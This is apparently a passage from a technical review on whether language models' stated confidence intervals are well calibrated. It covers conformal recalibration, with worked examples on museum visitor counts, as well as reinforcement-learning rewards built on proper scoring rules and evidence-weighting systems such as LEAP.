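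Smolin and Wilder found much better agreement in newer models. They asked models for 16 probabilities, ratings and decisions about each of 500 cases in medicine, the party game Werewolf and social science, and tested whether one hidden number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models, including versions of GPT-5.6, ranking cases by this number ordered 80% to 95% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, a single stated probability provided over 90% of this predictive power. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before they acted if the prompt described the action as a bet, but this effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

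Evidence is mixed on whether models use their confidence when deciding whether to answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models keep answering even when wrong answers carry heavy penalties, although their stated confidence is informative enough for them to decide when to abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that confidence does influence this decision. They calculated the difference between Gemma 3 27B's activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. Adding this difference to its activations on other questions made the model abstain less, and subtracting it made the model abstain more.

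In all four models that Kumaran and colleagues analysed, stated confidence and token probabilities each helped predict whether the model would abstain, even when the other was known. Activations contained further information that neither measure captured. This is good evidence that a model can hold more information about its uncertainty than it states, at least on multiple-choice questions. But more information may not mean more doubt, so the result doesn't show that stated intervals are too narrow for what the model believes. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that a model's stated confidence reflects how firmly it is committed to an answer more than whether the answer is right.

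### A belief that the words misreport

None of these betting and abstention experiments used numerical intervals, but Smolin and Wilder's bets would suit intervals well. One of their bets gains 19 points if an event happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't, so it breaks even at a probability of 5%, which is the probability a 90% interval leaves above its upper bound.

A decision used to test for a wider distribution has to depend on one of the stated bounds. The test by Yamin and colleagues, which checks whether a model's decisions contain information that its stated belief lacks, assumes that the model has stated its whole belief. An interval and a median give only three quantiles. If the decision is an order quantity set at the 75% quantile, it may contain information that those three lack, even when all three are honest.

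Suppose GPT-5.1 gives its Montreal range as a 90% interval, so that 4.96 million is its 95% quantile. In a fresh conversation, it accepts a bet that gains 4 points if the population is above 4.96 million and loses 1 point otherwise. This bet is worth taking only if the chance of a higher population is above 20%. The wording of the prompt could explain one such choice. But suppose the model also gives a probability above 20% when asked directly, and makes the same choice when the prompt describes penalties for errors instead of odds. If it does this on many questions, a single wider distribution explains all its answers except the stated bound, and the interval misreports what the model believes.

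If the model refuses the bet and gives a 5% probability that the population exceeds its upper bound, but populations on such questions exceed that bound 20% of the time, the interval matches the model's belief and the belief is wrong. Low coverage alone can't distinguish this case from one in which the model holds a wider distribution than it states. GPT-4o mini's token probabilities can't either, because they come from a different prompt and nobody has compared them with the model's decisions.

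Asking recent models directly for probabilities is probably the easiest test, since the models' answers predict their decisions well. A researcher could ask a model, in separate conversations, how likely Montreal's population is to exceed 4.8, 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 million. If the answers fall to 5% only at 5.1 million, the stated upper bound of 4.96 million is too low according to the model's own probabilities.

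## What does statistical recalibration repair?

Anyone who has questions with known answers can correct the width of a model's intervals without knowing why they were too narrow. The usual method is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed in the 1990s. Its simplest form, split conformal prediction, measures how far the intervals miss on those questions, then widens the intervals for new questions accordingly.

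### Ten museums

Suppose a model gives 80% intervals for the number of visitors at ten small museums on one day. The last column shows how far the true value lies outside the interval. If the true value is inside, the column shows its distance to the nearer bound as a negative number.

| Museum | Point estimate | Stated interval | True value | Distance outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 48–52 | 51 | −1 |
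| B | 40 | 38–42 | 37 | 1 |
| C | 60 | 58–64 | 63 | −1 |
| D | 30 | 27–33 | 35 | 2 |
| E | 80 | 75–85 | 78 | −3 |
| F | 70 | 65–75 | 79 | 4 |
| G | 90 | 84–96 | 81 | 3 |
| H | 100 | 90–115 | 121 | 6 |
| I | 120 | 105–135 | 112 | −7 |
| J | 110 | 95–130 | 145 | 15 |

Only four of the ten intervals contain the true value. The correction takes four steps.

1. Sort the distances: −7, −3, −1, −1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 15.
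2. Multiply the nominal level by the number of questions plus one, and round up. Here 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, which gives 9.
3. Take the ninth smallest distance, which is 6.
4. Extend every new interval by 6 at both ends. If the model states 55 to 65 for an eleventh museum, the corrected interval is 49 to 71.

If the intervals had been too wide, the distance in step 3 would have been negative and step 4 would have narrowed them.

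Ten questions are enough for an 80% or 90% interval but not for a 95% one, because 0.95 × 11 rounds up to 11 and ten questions give only ten distances. A 95% interval requires at least 19 questions, and a 99% interval at least 99.

### The guarantee and its condition

The corrected interval for a new question contains the true value with at least the nominal probability, provided that the old and new questions are exchangeable. This means that every order of the eleven museums was equally likely, so the new museum's distance is equally likely to take any of the eleven ranks. The corrected interval contains the true value exactly when that distance is among the nine smallest, which has a probability of 9/11, or 82%. This argument needs no assumption about the model or the shape of its errors. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) shows that, for *n* old questions,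 coverage exceeds the nominal level by at most 1/(*n* + 1) if ties are impossible.

Exchangeability can easily fail. A margin calculated from ten winter days may be too small for the summer holidays, and a new version of the model may make different errors. With forecasts, the old outcomes may also have been in the model's training data. If the model memorized them, its errors on them will be smaller than its errors on future outcomes.

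Fitting a prediction rule and measuring its errors on the same answers also breaks the guarantee. In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) recalibrated the ratings that language models gave to texts. On four reasoning datasets of about 200 texts each, one method's 90% intervals covered only 69% to 79% of the human ratings when GPT-4o mini was the judge. The researchers suspect that small samples caused the shortfall, but the guarantee holds on average for samples of any size, and they averaged over 30 random splits. A more likely cause is that the method fitted its prediction rule to the same ratings it used to measure the rule's errors, since a rule's errors look too small on its own training data.

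Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only to average coverage. A different set of ten museums would have given a different margin, and when intervals are based on ten questions, their actual coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. With 1,000 questions, the standard deviation is about 1 point. Coverage can also differ between kinds of question. In the earlier example with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, a constant margin of 19.2 gave 90% coverage overall, but it covered almost all of the easy questions and only 80% of the hard ones.

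### Adding a constant or multiplying the width

*LLMs are Overconfident* uses the procedure from the museum example. It can add the same constant to every interval because all answers in FermiEval are powers of ten. Adding 2 to an exponent therefore multiplies the bound by 100 on any question.

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* includes both percentages and quantities in the thousands, and no single constant suits both. The paper divides the error of each point estimate by the stated width, then takes the appropriate quantile *q* of these ratios. Each new interval is the point estimate plus or minus *q* times the stated width. For the ten museums, the ninth smallest ratio is 0.9, from museum F, where the error was 9 and the width 10.

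| Museum | Stated interval | Constant added | Width multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (estimate 50) | 48–52 | 42–58 | 46.4–53.6 |
| H (estimate 100) | 90–115 | 84–121 | 77.5–122.5 |

The two methods discard different information. The stated interval for H reaches 5 further up than down. Adding a constant preserves that difference, but the skew falls from 0.20 to 0.14 because the interval is longer. It also makes the widths more similar, so H's interval goes from about six times as wide as A's to 2.3 times as wide. Multiplying keeps the ratio between the widths but makes every interval symmetric.

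### Results for language models

Both studies report coverage close to the nominal level after recalibration. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, the interval scores also improved for all three models at every level. The table shows these scores averaged over the models (lower is better).

| Nominal level | Score before | Score after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29.3 | 21.9 | 25.2% |
| 95% | 59.5 | 43.0 | 27.8% |
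| 99% | 292.7 | 118.8 | 59.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a 54% reduction in the score without naming a model. That matches the result for GPT-4o mini at the 99% level, where the score fell from 237.6 to 109.0. At the same level, the other two models' scores fell by 62% and 61%.

The gain is largest at 99% because misses are penalized most heavily there and the models' coverage had hardly risen with the requested level. The researchers chose a separate constant for each level, so the recalibrated intervals widen as they should when the level rises. But that widening comes from constants fitted to the correct answers, and the models themselves are no better at judging how wide a 99% interval should be.

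The recalibrated 99% intervals are still poor. Most answers in FermiEval lie between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁴⁰, a range 60 powers of ten wide. Someone could give that range for every question without reading any of them and score better than GPT-4o mini's 109, if 1% of the answers fell outside it, by less than 24 powers of ten on average.

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, recalibration raised coverage from 9–44% to near 95% for most combinations of model, reasoning effort and dataset. The multiplier *q* was typically between 2 and 5. The formula adds *q* times the full stated width on each side of the estimate, so it makes the intervals four to ten times as wide, not two to five times as the paper concludes. If a model estimates that 18% of people have a condition and states a range of 14% to 22%, a multiplier of 3 gives 18% plus or minus 24 points, or 0% to 42% once impossible negative values are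 cut off. That interval would contain a true value of 40%, but it is too wide to be of much use to a health planner.

A single answer also determined each multiplier. The researchers set aside 30% of the questions for each combination, or at most 30, and with 19 to 38 questions the multiplier for a 95% interval is always the largest ratio. One very large error therefore widens all the other intervals in that dataset. The paper recommends at least 15 questions per group, which is slightly too few for 95% coverage, because even the largest of 15 ratios guarantees only 15/16, or 93.75%.

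### Intervals with no width

Now suppose the model had given only point estimates. A researcher can treat each one as an interval of zero width, so museum H gets "100 to 100", and apply the same four steps. The distances are now the absolute errors of the point estimates: 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 8, 9, 9, 21 and 35. The ninth smallest is 21, so every new interval is the point estimate plus or minus 21. The guarantee is the same as before. With a target of 90% and enough questions, these intervals would reach 90% coverage, even though the model gave no information about its uncertainty.

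Restored coverage is no evidence that the stated intervals expressed a belief. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) note that the coverage guarantee holds even if the measure of uncertainty is random noise, but how useful the result is depends on how well that measure ranks the errors. Qin and Andriushchenko distinguish correcting a forecaster from testing whether a model can produce calibrated intervals unaided. Multiplying the width can't widen an interval of zero width, but it can restore coverage for intervals produced by any padding rule. For example, if every stated width is 10% of the estimate, the recalibrated width is a larger percentage of the estimate.

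The useful comparison is between recalibrated stated intervals and recalibrated padding.

| Intervals for the ten museums | Margin or multiplier | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, uncorrected | | 14.2 |
| Stated, constant added | 6 on each side | 26.2 |
| Stated, width multiplied | 0.9 × width on each side | 25.6 |
| Point estimates with a fixed margin | 21 on each side | 42.0 |

All three corrected sets contain nine of the ten true values, but the ones based on stated intervals are almost 40% narrower because the model stated narrow intervals where its errors were small. A real comparison would use separate test questions and the interval score, as in the padded-baseline test.

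Neither study of stated intervals reports this comparison, although it would require no new answers from the models. Results from ordinary statistical models show how large the difference can be. Across eleven datasets, Romano and colleagues found that 90% intervals with a fixed margin around a neural network's predictions averaged 2.16 in length. When they trained the network to predict the two quantiles and then added a constant, the intervals averaged 1.40, about a third less, with the same coverage.

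The closest comparison for language models concerns ratings and uses token probabilities instead of stated intervals. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), models that process both images and text rated answers about images from 1 to 5. For one of these models, LLaVA-Critic-7B, 90% intervals with a fixed margin had an average width of 3.23, where the maximum possible width is 4. The best-balanced method, which used the probabilities of all five ratings, reduced the average width by only 6%, to 3.05, at the same coverage. A third method, by Romano and colleagues, covered 99.6% of the human ratings, but its intervals had an average width of 3.95, almost the whole scale.

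Kumar and colleagues also calibrated easy, medium and hard tasks separately, which narrowed the intervals on easy tasks and raised coverage on hard ones. This helps with the problem that coverage is only an average, but the improvement can't be credited to the model, because the researchers sorted the tasks using human ratings.

### Treating the two sides separately

If a model usually guesses too low, the true values it misses are mostly above its intervals, and extending both ends equally makes the intervals wider than necessary on the lower side. Romano and colleagues therefore describe a version that corrects each bound separately, using the distances between that bound and the true values. For an 80% interval, it allows 10% of true values to fall beyond each bound. With ten questions, the rule selects the largest miss in each direction. For the museums, these are 3 below (G) and 15 above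 (J), so new intervals extend 3 further down and 15 further up.

Setting a separate margin for each side gives a stronger guarantee, since it limits the misses on each side and not just their total. It also usually makes the intervals wider. The museum intervals grow by 18 instead of 12, and in the experiments by Romano and colleagues the average length rose from 1.40 to 1.58. *Asymmetric conformal prediction with penalized kernel sum-of-squares* (2026) reports longer intervals in about 69% of cases, with no better coverage in the regions where coverage was worst. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026), however, finds that separate margins can be an advantage in many cases, for example when the errors are skewed.

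Separate upper and lower margins are no evidence of a belief either. Katona, de Jong and Gunawardena (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Reduced-Order Surrogate Models Applied to Cloud Microphysics*, put unequal margins around predictions of cloud droplet sizes, which can't be negative. They computed the margins from past errors alone, so the intervals are sensibly asymmetric even though the prediction model gave no uncertainty estimate.

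Researchers have tried the two-sided version on language models, but apparently not on intervals the models stated. Sheng and colleagues applied it to token probabilities for ratings, where it gave wider intervals than the ordinary version in 21 of 24 combinations of model and task. *Can VLMs Reliably Assess Sidewalk Accessibility Attributes from Pedestrian-Level Imagery?* (2026) applies it to repeated answers about physical dimensions, such as the width of a pavement in a photograph.

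Another method learns how asymmetric each interval should be. *Skew-adaptive conformal prediction* trains separate statistical models to predict the outcome, the size of the error and its direction. Its 90% intervals were 3% to 18% narrower than symmetric ones on seven datasets, including house prices and bicycle rentals. The paper doesn't test language models.

Its formula also allows a simple test of the lean that a language model states. Instead of training anything, a researcher can multiply the lower and upper sides of each stated interval by the same factor *r*:

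[*m* − *r*(*m* − *l*), *m* + *r*(*u* − *m*)].

This preserves both the relative widths and the skew. For the museums, *r* is 1.75, and the interval for H becomes 82.5 to 126.25. The average width is 24.9, compared with 25.6 for symmetric intervals with the same relative widths. If a real model's intervals scored better on new questions with their stated skew than without it, the skew would contain information that no symmetric recalibration can supply.

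## How can models be trained to give intervals they can justify?

Recalibration applies the same correction to every interval, so it can't teach a model which questions need a wider one. Training might, because it changes the model itself. For an interval to count as justified, its bounds must follow from reasons the model states and move when someone removes or changes those reasons, and intervals of this kind must beat the padded baseline on new questions.

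GPT-5.1 gave reasons for its Montreal range, but reasons alone don't justify the range. A model could meet only the last condition if it could distinguish hard questions from easy ones but couldn't explain how. Its intervals would be useful, but nobody could check what they were based on.

### One question, four answers

In reinforcement learning, a model answers questions, a formula scores the answers, and training makes the answers with better scores more likely. The interval score can be that formula because a model gets the best expected score by giving bounds that match its own probabilities. Suppose the model must give an 80% interval for attendance at a local football match, so the penalty factor 2/α is 10.

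1. The model answers the question four times, each time with fresh reasoning and a new interval.
2. After the match, the researchers compute the interval score of each answer.
3. They subtract each score from the average of the four. The result, called the advantage, is positive for answers that did better than average.
4. They adjust the model so that every token in the answers with a positive advantage becomes slightly more likely, including the reasoning, and every token in the others slightly less likely. A larger advantage causes a larger change.
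5. They repeat this with thousands of other questions.

| Interval | Score if 600 people come | Advantage | Score if 700 people come | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480–560 | 480 | −190 | 1,480 | −490 |
| 500–620 | 120 | +170 | 920 | +70 |
| 450–750 | 300 | −10 | 300 | +690 |
| 520–580 | 260 | +30 | 1,260 | −270 |
| **Average** | 290 | | 990 | |

If 600 people come, training makes the model slightly more likely to give the interval from 520 to 580, although it missed, and slightly less likely to give the widest one, although it hit. If 700 come, training raises the probability of the widest interval far more than any other. Only one of these outcomes happens, so the model learns little about the right width from a single match.

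An interval that is too narrow can score better than a correct one on most questions. If errors follow a normal curve, an interval half as wide as a correct 90% interval, centred on the same estimate, gets the better score on 63% of questions, because it is shorter and the truth is usually close to the estimate. But its average score is 52% worse, because its misses are penalised so heavily. The model can therefore learn the right width only if training gives the rare large penalties their full weight.

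### Rewards for stated confidence

Researchers first tried such rewards on confidence in a single answer, which is either right or wrong. Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident guess costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *q* as well, and subtracted a penalty known as the Brier score:

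reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the best confidence to state is *p*, and the expected reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This grows with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

Some other proper scores would undermine that incentive. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct has an expected reward of about −0.19, while deliberate nonsense with a stated confidence of 0% gets 0. Interval questions don't have this problem, because the model can't choose which quantity the researchers score.

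Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs for a third of the questions, both for another third, and neither for the rest, so that missing evidence gave the model a reason to be unsure. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Ranking is the chance that a correct answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, so a score of 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

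| Reward | Test questions | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Same kind as in training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier | Same kind as in training | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Correctness only | Six other datasets | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier | Six other datasets | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

A model that always states 100% would produce the same figures as the correctness-only reward, since its calibration error would equal its error rate. The Brier penalty reduced calibration error to 0.03, but stating 62% on every question would have done that too. The rise in ranking from 0.50 to 0.69 is better evidence that the stated confidence carries real information. The ranking held up on the other datasets, although calibration error rose to 0.21. So on unfamiliar questions, the stated confidence still helped identify doubtful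 answers, but it was a poor measure of how doubtful they were.

Several proper scores could serve as the penalty, and honest probabilities get the best expected score under all of them. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, 2026) examined whether the choice matters by training OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B with five of these scores. They trained on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events and tested on 965 others. "Yes" was the right answer to 28.5% of the test questions, so stating 28.5% every time would give a baseline Brier score of 0.204.

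| Training reward | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8), more weight on low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8), more weight near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Training with the logarithmic or Brier score roughly doubled the model's advantage over the constant forecast. Calibration improved much more than ranking, so a good part of the gain probably came from shifting the model's probabilities as a whole. The differences between the rewards are less certain, since each row after the first comes from a single training run. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier runs with three random seeds, the small differences in overall performance depended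 on the seed. Still, the weak result for Beta(8,8) suggests that a model can learn poorly from a proper score. The choice between scoring intervals on the original scale and on a logarithmic scale could therefore affect what a model learns.

### Why the size of a penalty matters

The most common training method of this kind, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), adds a step to the football example by dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Turtel and colleagues left this step out because it makes the strength of the learning signal depend on which forecasts are in the group, when it should depend only on the proper score. They also dropped a common penalty for moving away from the original model, since it would reduce forecast quality to keep the two models similar.

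With only two answers per group, dividing by the standard deviation always gives the better answer +1 and the other −1, however large the difference between them. An interval half as wide as it should be scores better than one of the correct width on 63% of questions, so training would favour the narrower interval.

Larger groups preserve some of the differences in size but still shrink the rare large penalties. In the football example, the standard deviation of the four scores is 128 if 600 people come and 446 if 700 come. Suppose the true probabilities of these outcomes are 80% and 20%. Dividing by the standard deviation makes training on these four answers work as if 700 had a probability of about 7%. An 80% interval should leave no more than 10% above its upper bound, so it has to reach 700 if that outcome has a probability of 20%, but could stop at 600 if the probability is 7%.

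Bereket and Leskovec showed in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) that the division can make models overconfident about yes-or-no outcomes. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to questions with several possible answers. They proved that, for large groups, the division has the same effect as dividing each outcome's probability by the spread of rewards under that outcome, then rescaling so the probabilities add up to 1. In principle this can make forecasts too confident or too cautious, but in their experiments with the open model GLM-4.5-Air it made them too confident. The Brier and logarithmic scores both got worse, although the model picked the right outcome about as often as before. Someone who checked only the point estimates of a model trained on intervals could miss the same fault.

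### Rewards for quantities

Qin and Andriushchenko propose using their interval score on logarithms as a reward for training forecasters, but leave this to future work. No published study seems to have used an interval or pinball score as the reward for training a language model to state intervals. Two studies come closest. The reward in *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) combines an interval score with coverage, width and three other components, but the model works on tables of data. *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction* (2025) trains a language model with the pinball loss, after replacing the part that produces words with one that outputs quantiles of a price. The resulting model may give good intervals, but it can't give reasons for them.

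Three studies from 2026 have trained language models on numerical distributions with the CRPS, which rewards probability close to the true value. *GPU Forecasters* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of the three to stated intervals. It trained GPT-OSS-20B to predict how much faster or slower a program would run on a graphics chip than a reference program. After brief reasoning, the model divided its probability among eight ordered ranges of speed. One reward counted only whether the range it named was correct, and two others added a score for all eight probabilities.

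| Reward | Calibration error | Average error of the predicted speedup |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.441 | 0.643 |
| Correct range | 0.410 | 0.761 |
| Correct range and CRPS | 0.416 | 0.743 |
| Correct range and Brier | 0.335 | 0.773 |

The Brier score did better than the CRPS, which is surprising because the Brier score ignores the order of the ranges. The different scales of the two scores may explain this. A forecast that puts all its probability one range away from the truth loses 1 point under the Brier score but only 1/7 of a point under the CRPS. Naming the correct range earns 1 point, so adding the CRPS hardly changed the total reward for near misses, and its results are close to those from rewarding correctness alone. The calibration error also counts only exact hits, which favors the Brier score.

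Khan and colleagues also checked whether the model's errors shrank as its confidence rose. On their scale, 0 means the errors always shrank and 1 means they always grew. Training on correctness alone raised the value from the original model's 0.22 to 0.52, and adding the Brier score lowered it to 0.05. This is good evidence that the model's confidence carried information about uncertainty, because it became a better guide to the size of the errors even though the errors grew.

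Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, trained the sampled distribution instead. Their model gives 12 single-number answers to each question, and the reward treats them together as a distribution. Each answer's reward is the amount by which it improves the CRPS of the whole set. In the paper's example, the true value is 5 and three answers are 3, 4 and 8. Their CRPS is 0.89, which worsens to 1.25 if either the 8 or the 4 is removed and to 1.00 if the 3 is removed. The 8 therefore gets the same reward as the 4, despite being three times as far from the true value, because it is the only answer above it. A reward based on squared error would penalize the 8 most and push all the answers together.

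Park and colleagues report that this reward improved calibration and usually accuracy compared with squared error. For example, the rank correlation between predicted and measured program runtimes rose from 0.60 to 0.66. But their formula slightly underestimates the spread of the answers, because its average distance between answers includes the zero distance from each answer to itself. With 12 answers, this reduces the reward for spread by 8%. If the outcomes follow a normal curve, the model then maximizes its expected reward by giving a distribution about 15% too narrow, and its 90% intervals contain the outcome only 84% of the time. Leaving the zeros out of the average would correct this.

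Training directly on the CRPS may not be the best way to improve it. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels via Exact Likelihood*, compared it with ordinary likelihood training, which raises the probability of the digits in the correct number. On an artificial task with exact answers, likelihood training reached a CRPS of 0.2165, about 1.5% better than the 0.2197 from direct training. That difference is small, and the direct method was noisy because each step compared the model's distribution with the truth at only 2 of 9,999 thresholds. But likelihood training is simpler, so a reward for intervals should have to beat it to justify the added complexity.

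The same paper addresses a fault in the training data that would especially distort upper bounds. If a researcher stops every program after ten seconds, the slowest runtimes are known only to be "more than ten seconds". Leaving those programs out teaches the model that long runtimes are rarer than they are. Yan and colleagues instead train on the total probability of all numbers that are consistent with what was recorded. The model writes numbers digit by digit, which makes this total easier to compute. For example, the probability of a three-digit number between 440 and 449 is the probability that it starts with 44. When artificial time limits hid 45% of the runtimes in the training data, this method gave a 6.8% better CRPS than leaving the incomplete cases out.

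### A better margin is the easiest lesson

A proper reward doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to judge each question. In the earlier example with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, the model might start by giving its estimate plus or minus 8 every time.

| Intervals (nominal level 90%) | Average interval score |
|---|---|
| Margin of 8 on every question | 74.6 |
| Best fixed margin, 19.2 | 52.6 |
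| Margin that fits each question | 41.3 |

Two thirds of the possible improvement comes from changing one number. The model can learn this change first and fastest because it helps on average, whatever the question is about. To get the rest, the model has to find features that distinguish hard questions from easy ones. When questions differ less in difficulty, this remaining gain is smaller, and noise in individual outcomes could easily hide it.

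The training questions therefore need to differ in difficulty in ways the model can detect. Damani and colleagues created such differences by removing paragraphs. Ye and colleagues asked about the same event on several dates before the outcome, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks. Training on these tasks gave a Brier score of 0.626 on new events, compared with 0.668 from training on one date per event. The score improved by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days. The method suits quantities well, because a model could forecast a city's population three years, one year and one month before the official figure appears, and its intervals should become narrower. But a model could learn to widen every interval by the same percentage for each extra month, so the padded baseline's margin should also depend on the time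 left.

Another experiment by Ye and colleagues helps separate better defaults from better use of evidence. When they gave the trained and original models the same news articles, the trained model's Brier score was 0.060 better. Without any articles, it was still 0.035 better, so more than half of the advantage didn't depend on them. Some of that may come from applying knowledge to the question itself, but some could be the equivalent of a better standard margin. The remaining 0.025 suggests that the trained model also used the articles better.

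None of this ensures that the stated reasons are the real ones. The reward used by Turtel and colleagues depends, by design, only on the final probability and the outcome, and training strengthens all the text in a successful answer, including arguments that had nothing to do with its success. An explanation written after the bounds can't have influenced them. Reasoning written before them can, but the model could still add its usual margin and write a reason that fits. A long explanation is also little evidence of a good forecast. Of the five models that Turtel and colleagues trained, the one with the longest answers (about 2,700 tokens each, compared with 360 for the briefest) had the worst Brier score.

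### Taking the choice of width away from the model

If a model's interval widths can't be trusted, the model could supply only the evidence and let a formula compute the interval. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system. For a numerical question, a language model reads one piece of evidence at a time and extracts the answer that the evidence suggests. It also labels the evidence, for example as strong or weak. A fixed table turns the labels into a standard deviation, as a share of the quantity's typical size. The share starts at 0.08 for a direct measurement, 0.18 for an indirect sign and 0.45 for background information, and each further label multiplies it by a set factor.

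For example, a strong and reliable figure for the exact quantity, published by a top source within the past week, gets 0.08 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.028. The table's lower limit raises this to 0.03. Weak background information from a poor source can get as much as 0.94. (If repeated readings of the same evidence disagree, the system increases the standard deviation further.)

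The formula then combines the evidence with a starting estimate, taken from past data where possible, and weights each value by 1 divided by its variance. Suppose the estimate of attendance from past matches is 500 with a standard deviation of 100, and the estimate from ticket sales is 600 with a standard deviation of 50. The ticket sales estimate gets four times the weight, so the combined estimate is 580. The combined standard deviation is 44.7, which gives a 90% interval of 506 to 654. Without the ticket sales, the interval would be 336 to 664. Anyone can repeat this calculation and see what each piece of evidence contributed.

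Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with a baseline in which the same models read all the evidence at once and stated a number with a range. The table shows a rescaled CRPS for numerical questions (lower is better).

| Model | Range stated by the model | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.541 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.492 | 0.142 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.243 | 0.161 |
| Grok 4.20 Fast | 0.128 | 0.117 |
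| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.259 | 0.258 |

LEAP did better with every model, but only 52 of the benchmark's 347 questions are numerical, so a few huge errors could account for the largest gains. When LEAP has past data, it guards against such errors by ignoring any value more than four standard deviations from the starting estimate, which catches many mistakes with units. It can also use past data that the other method doesn't receive. In a separate test on 60 questions of all types, giving the other method the same starting estimate closed about 30% of the gap in the benchmark's main score. No experiment kept LEAP's estimates and replaced only its widths with the model's own, so the results don't show that the table sets better widths than the models do.

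The table also discards information that a good forecaster would use. Its intervals are always symmetric, so news that rules out only high values can't shorten the upper side alone. Their width also doesn't depend on how much the sources disagree. If the ticket sales had suggested 850 instead of 600, the interval would be 706 to 854, as wide as before, although two sources so far apart should make a forecaster less certain. And Chen and colleagues fixed the numbers in the table in advance instead of fitting them to past errors, so the intervals may not have the right coverage. Recalibration could correct their average width, but they would still be symmetric and wouldn't widen when sources disagree.

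LEAP's intervals follow from stated evidence and change when someone removes that evidence, so by design they meet two of the three conditions for a justified interval. It is unknown whether they beat the padded baseline. A trained model could in principle meet all three conditions and also handle conflicting or one-sided evidence.

### Testing a trained model

The test questions should have answers that became known after training, and each question should appear in several versions, in separate conversations. The earlier tests with one-sided evidence and restated units also apply here, and the table lists two more.

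| Change to the question | Response of a justified interval | Response of a learned margin |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the evidence the model cited for a bound | That bound moves, and coverage stays near the nominal level | Nothing changes, or the interval widens by a standard amount |
| Replace the names with nonsense | The interval widens to fit what little is known | The usual width remains |

A test that removes the evidence a model cited needs a control, especially if the model was trained on questions with missing paragraphs, because it may have learned to give wider intervals when the prompt is shorter. Replacing the evidence with irrelevant text of the same length keeps prompt length from affecting the result. A second control is to remove something the model didn't cite, which should have little effect on the interval if the model's stated reasons are complete.

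Training might only teach a model a better default margin. A model that used 0.4 for correlations, instead of GPT-4o's habitual 0.1, could look well calibrated on ordinary questions. To check for this, researchers should compare the widths of its intervals when questions use real names and when they use nonsense names. If the real names improve the estimates but the widths hardly change, the model has probably just learned a better default margin.

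The trained model's intervals should also beat both the padded baseline around its own estimates and the original model's intervals after recalibration. If they do no better than the recalibrated intervals, rescaling the original intervals by a single multiplier would have achieved nearly as much as the training, with almost no effort.

Some test questions should also have a correct interval that researchers can calculate. For the football match, a prompt could give the two estimates and their standard deviations, and say that the errors are independent and normally distributed. The model's 90% interval should then be close to 506 to 654 with the ticket sales and 336 to 664 without them. A model that answers 480 to 680 with the ticket sales and 400 to 600 without them has moved its estimate correctly but kept its margin at 100.
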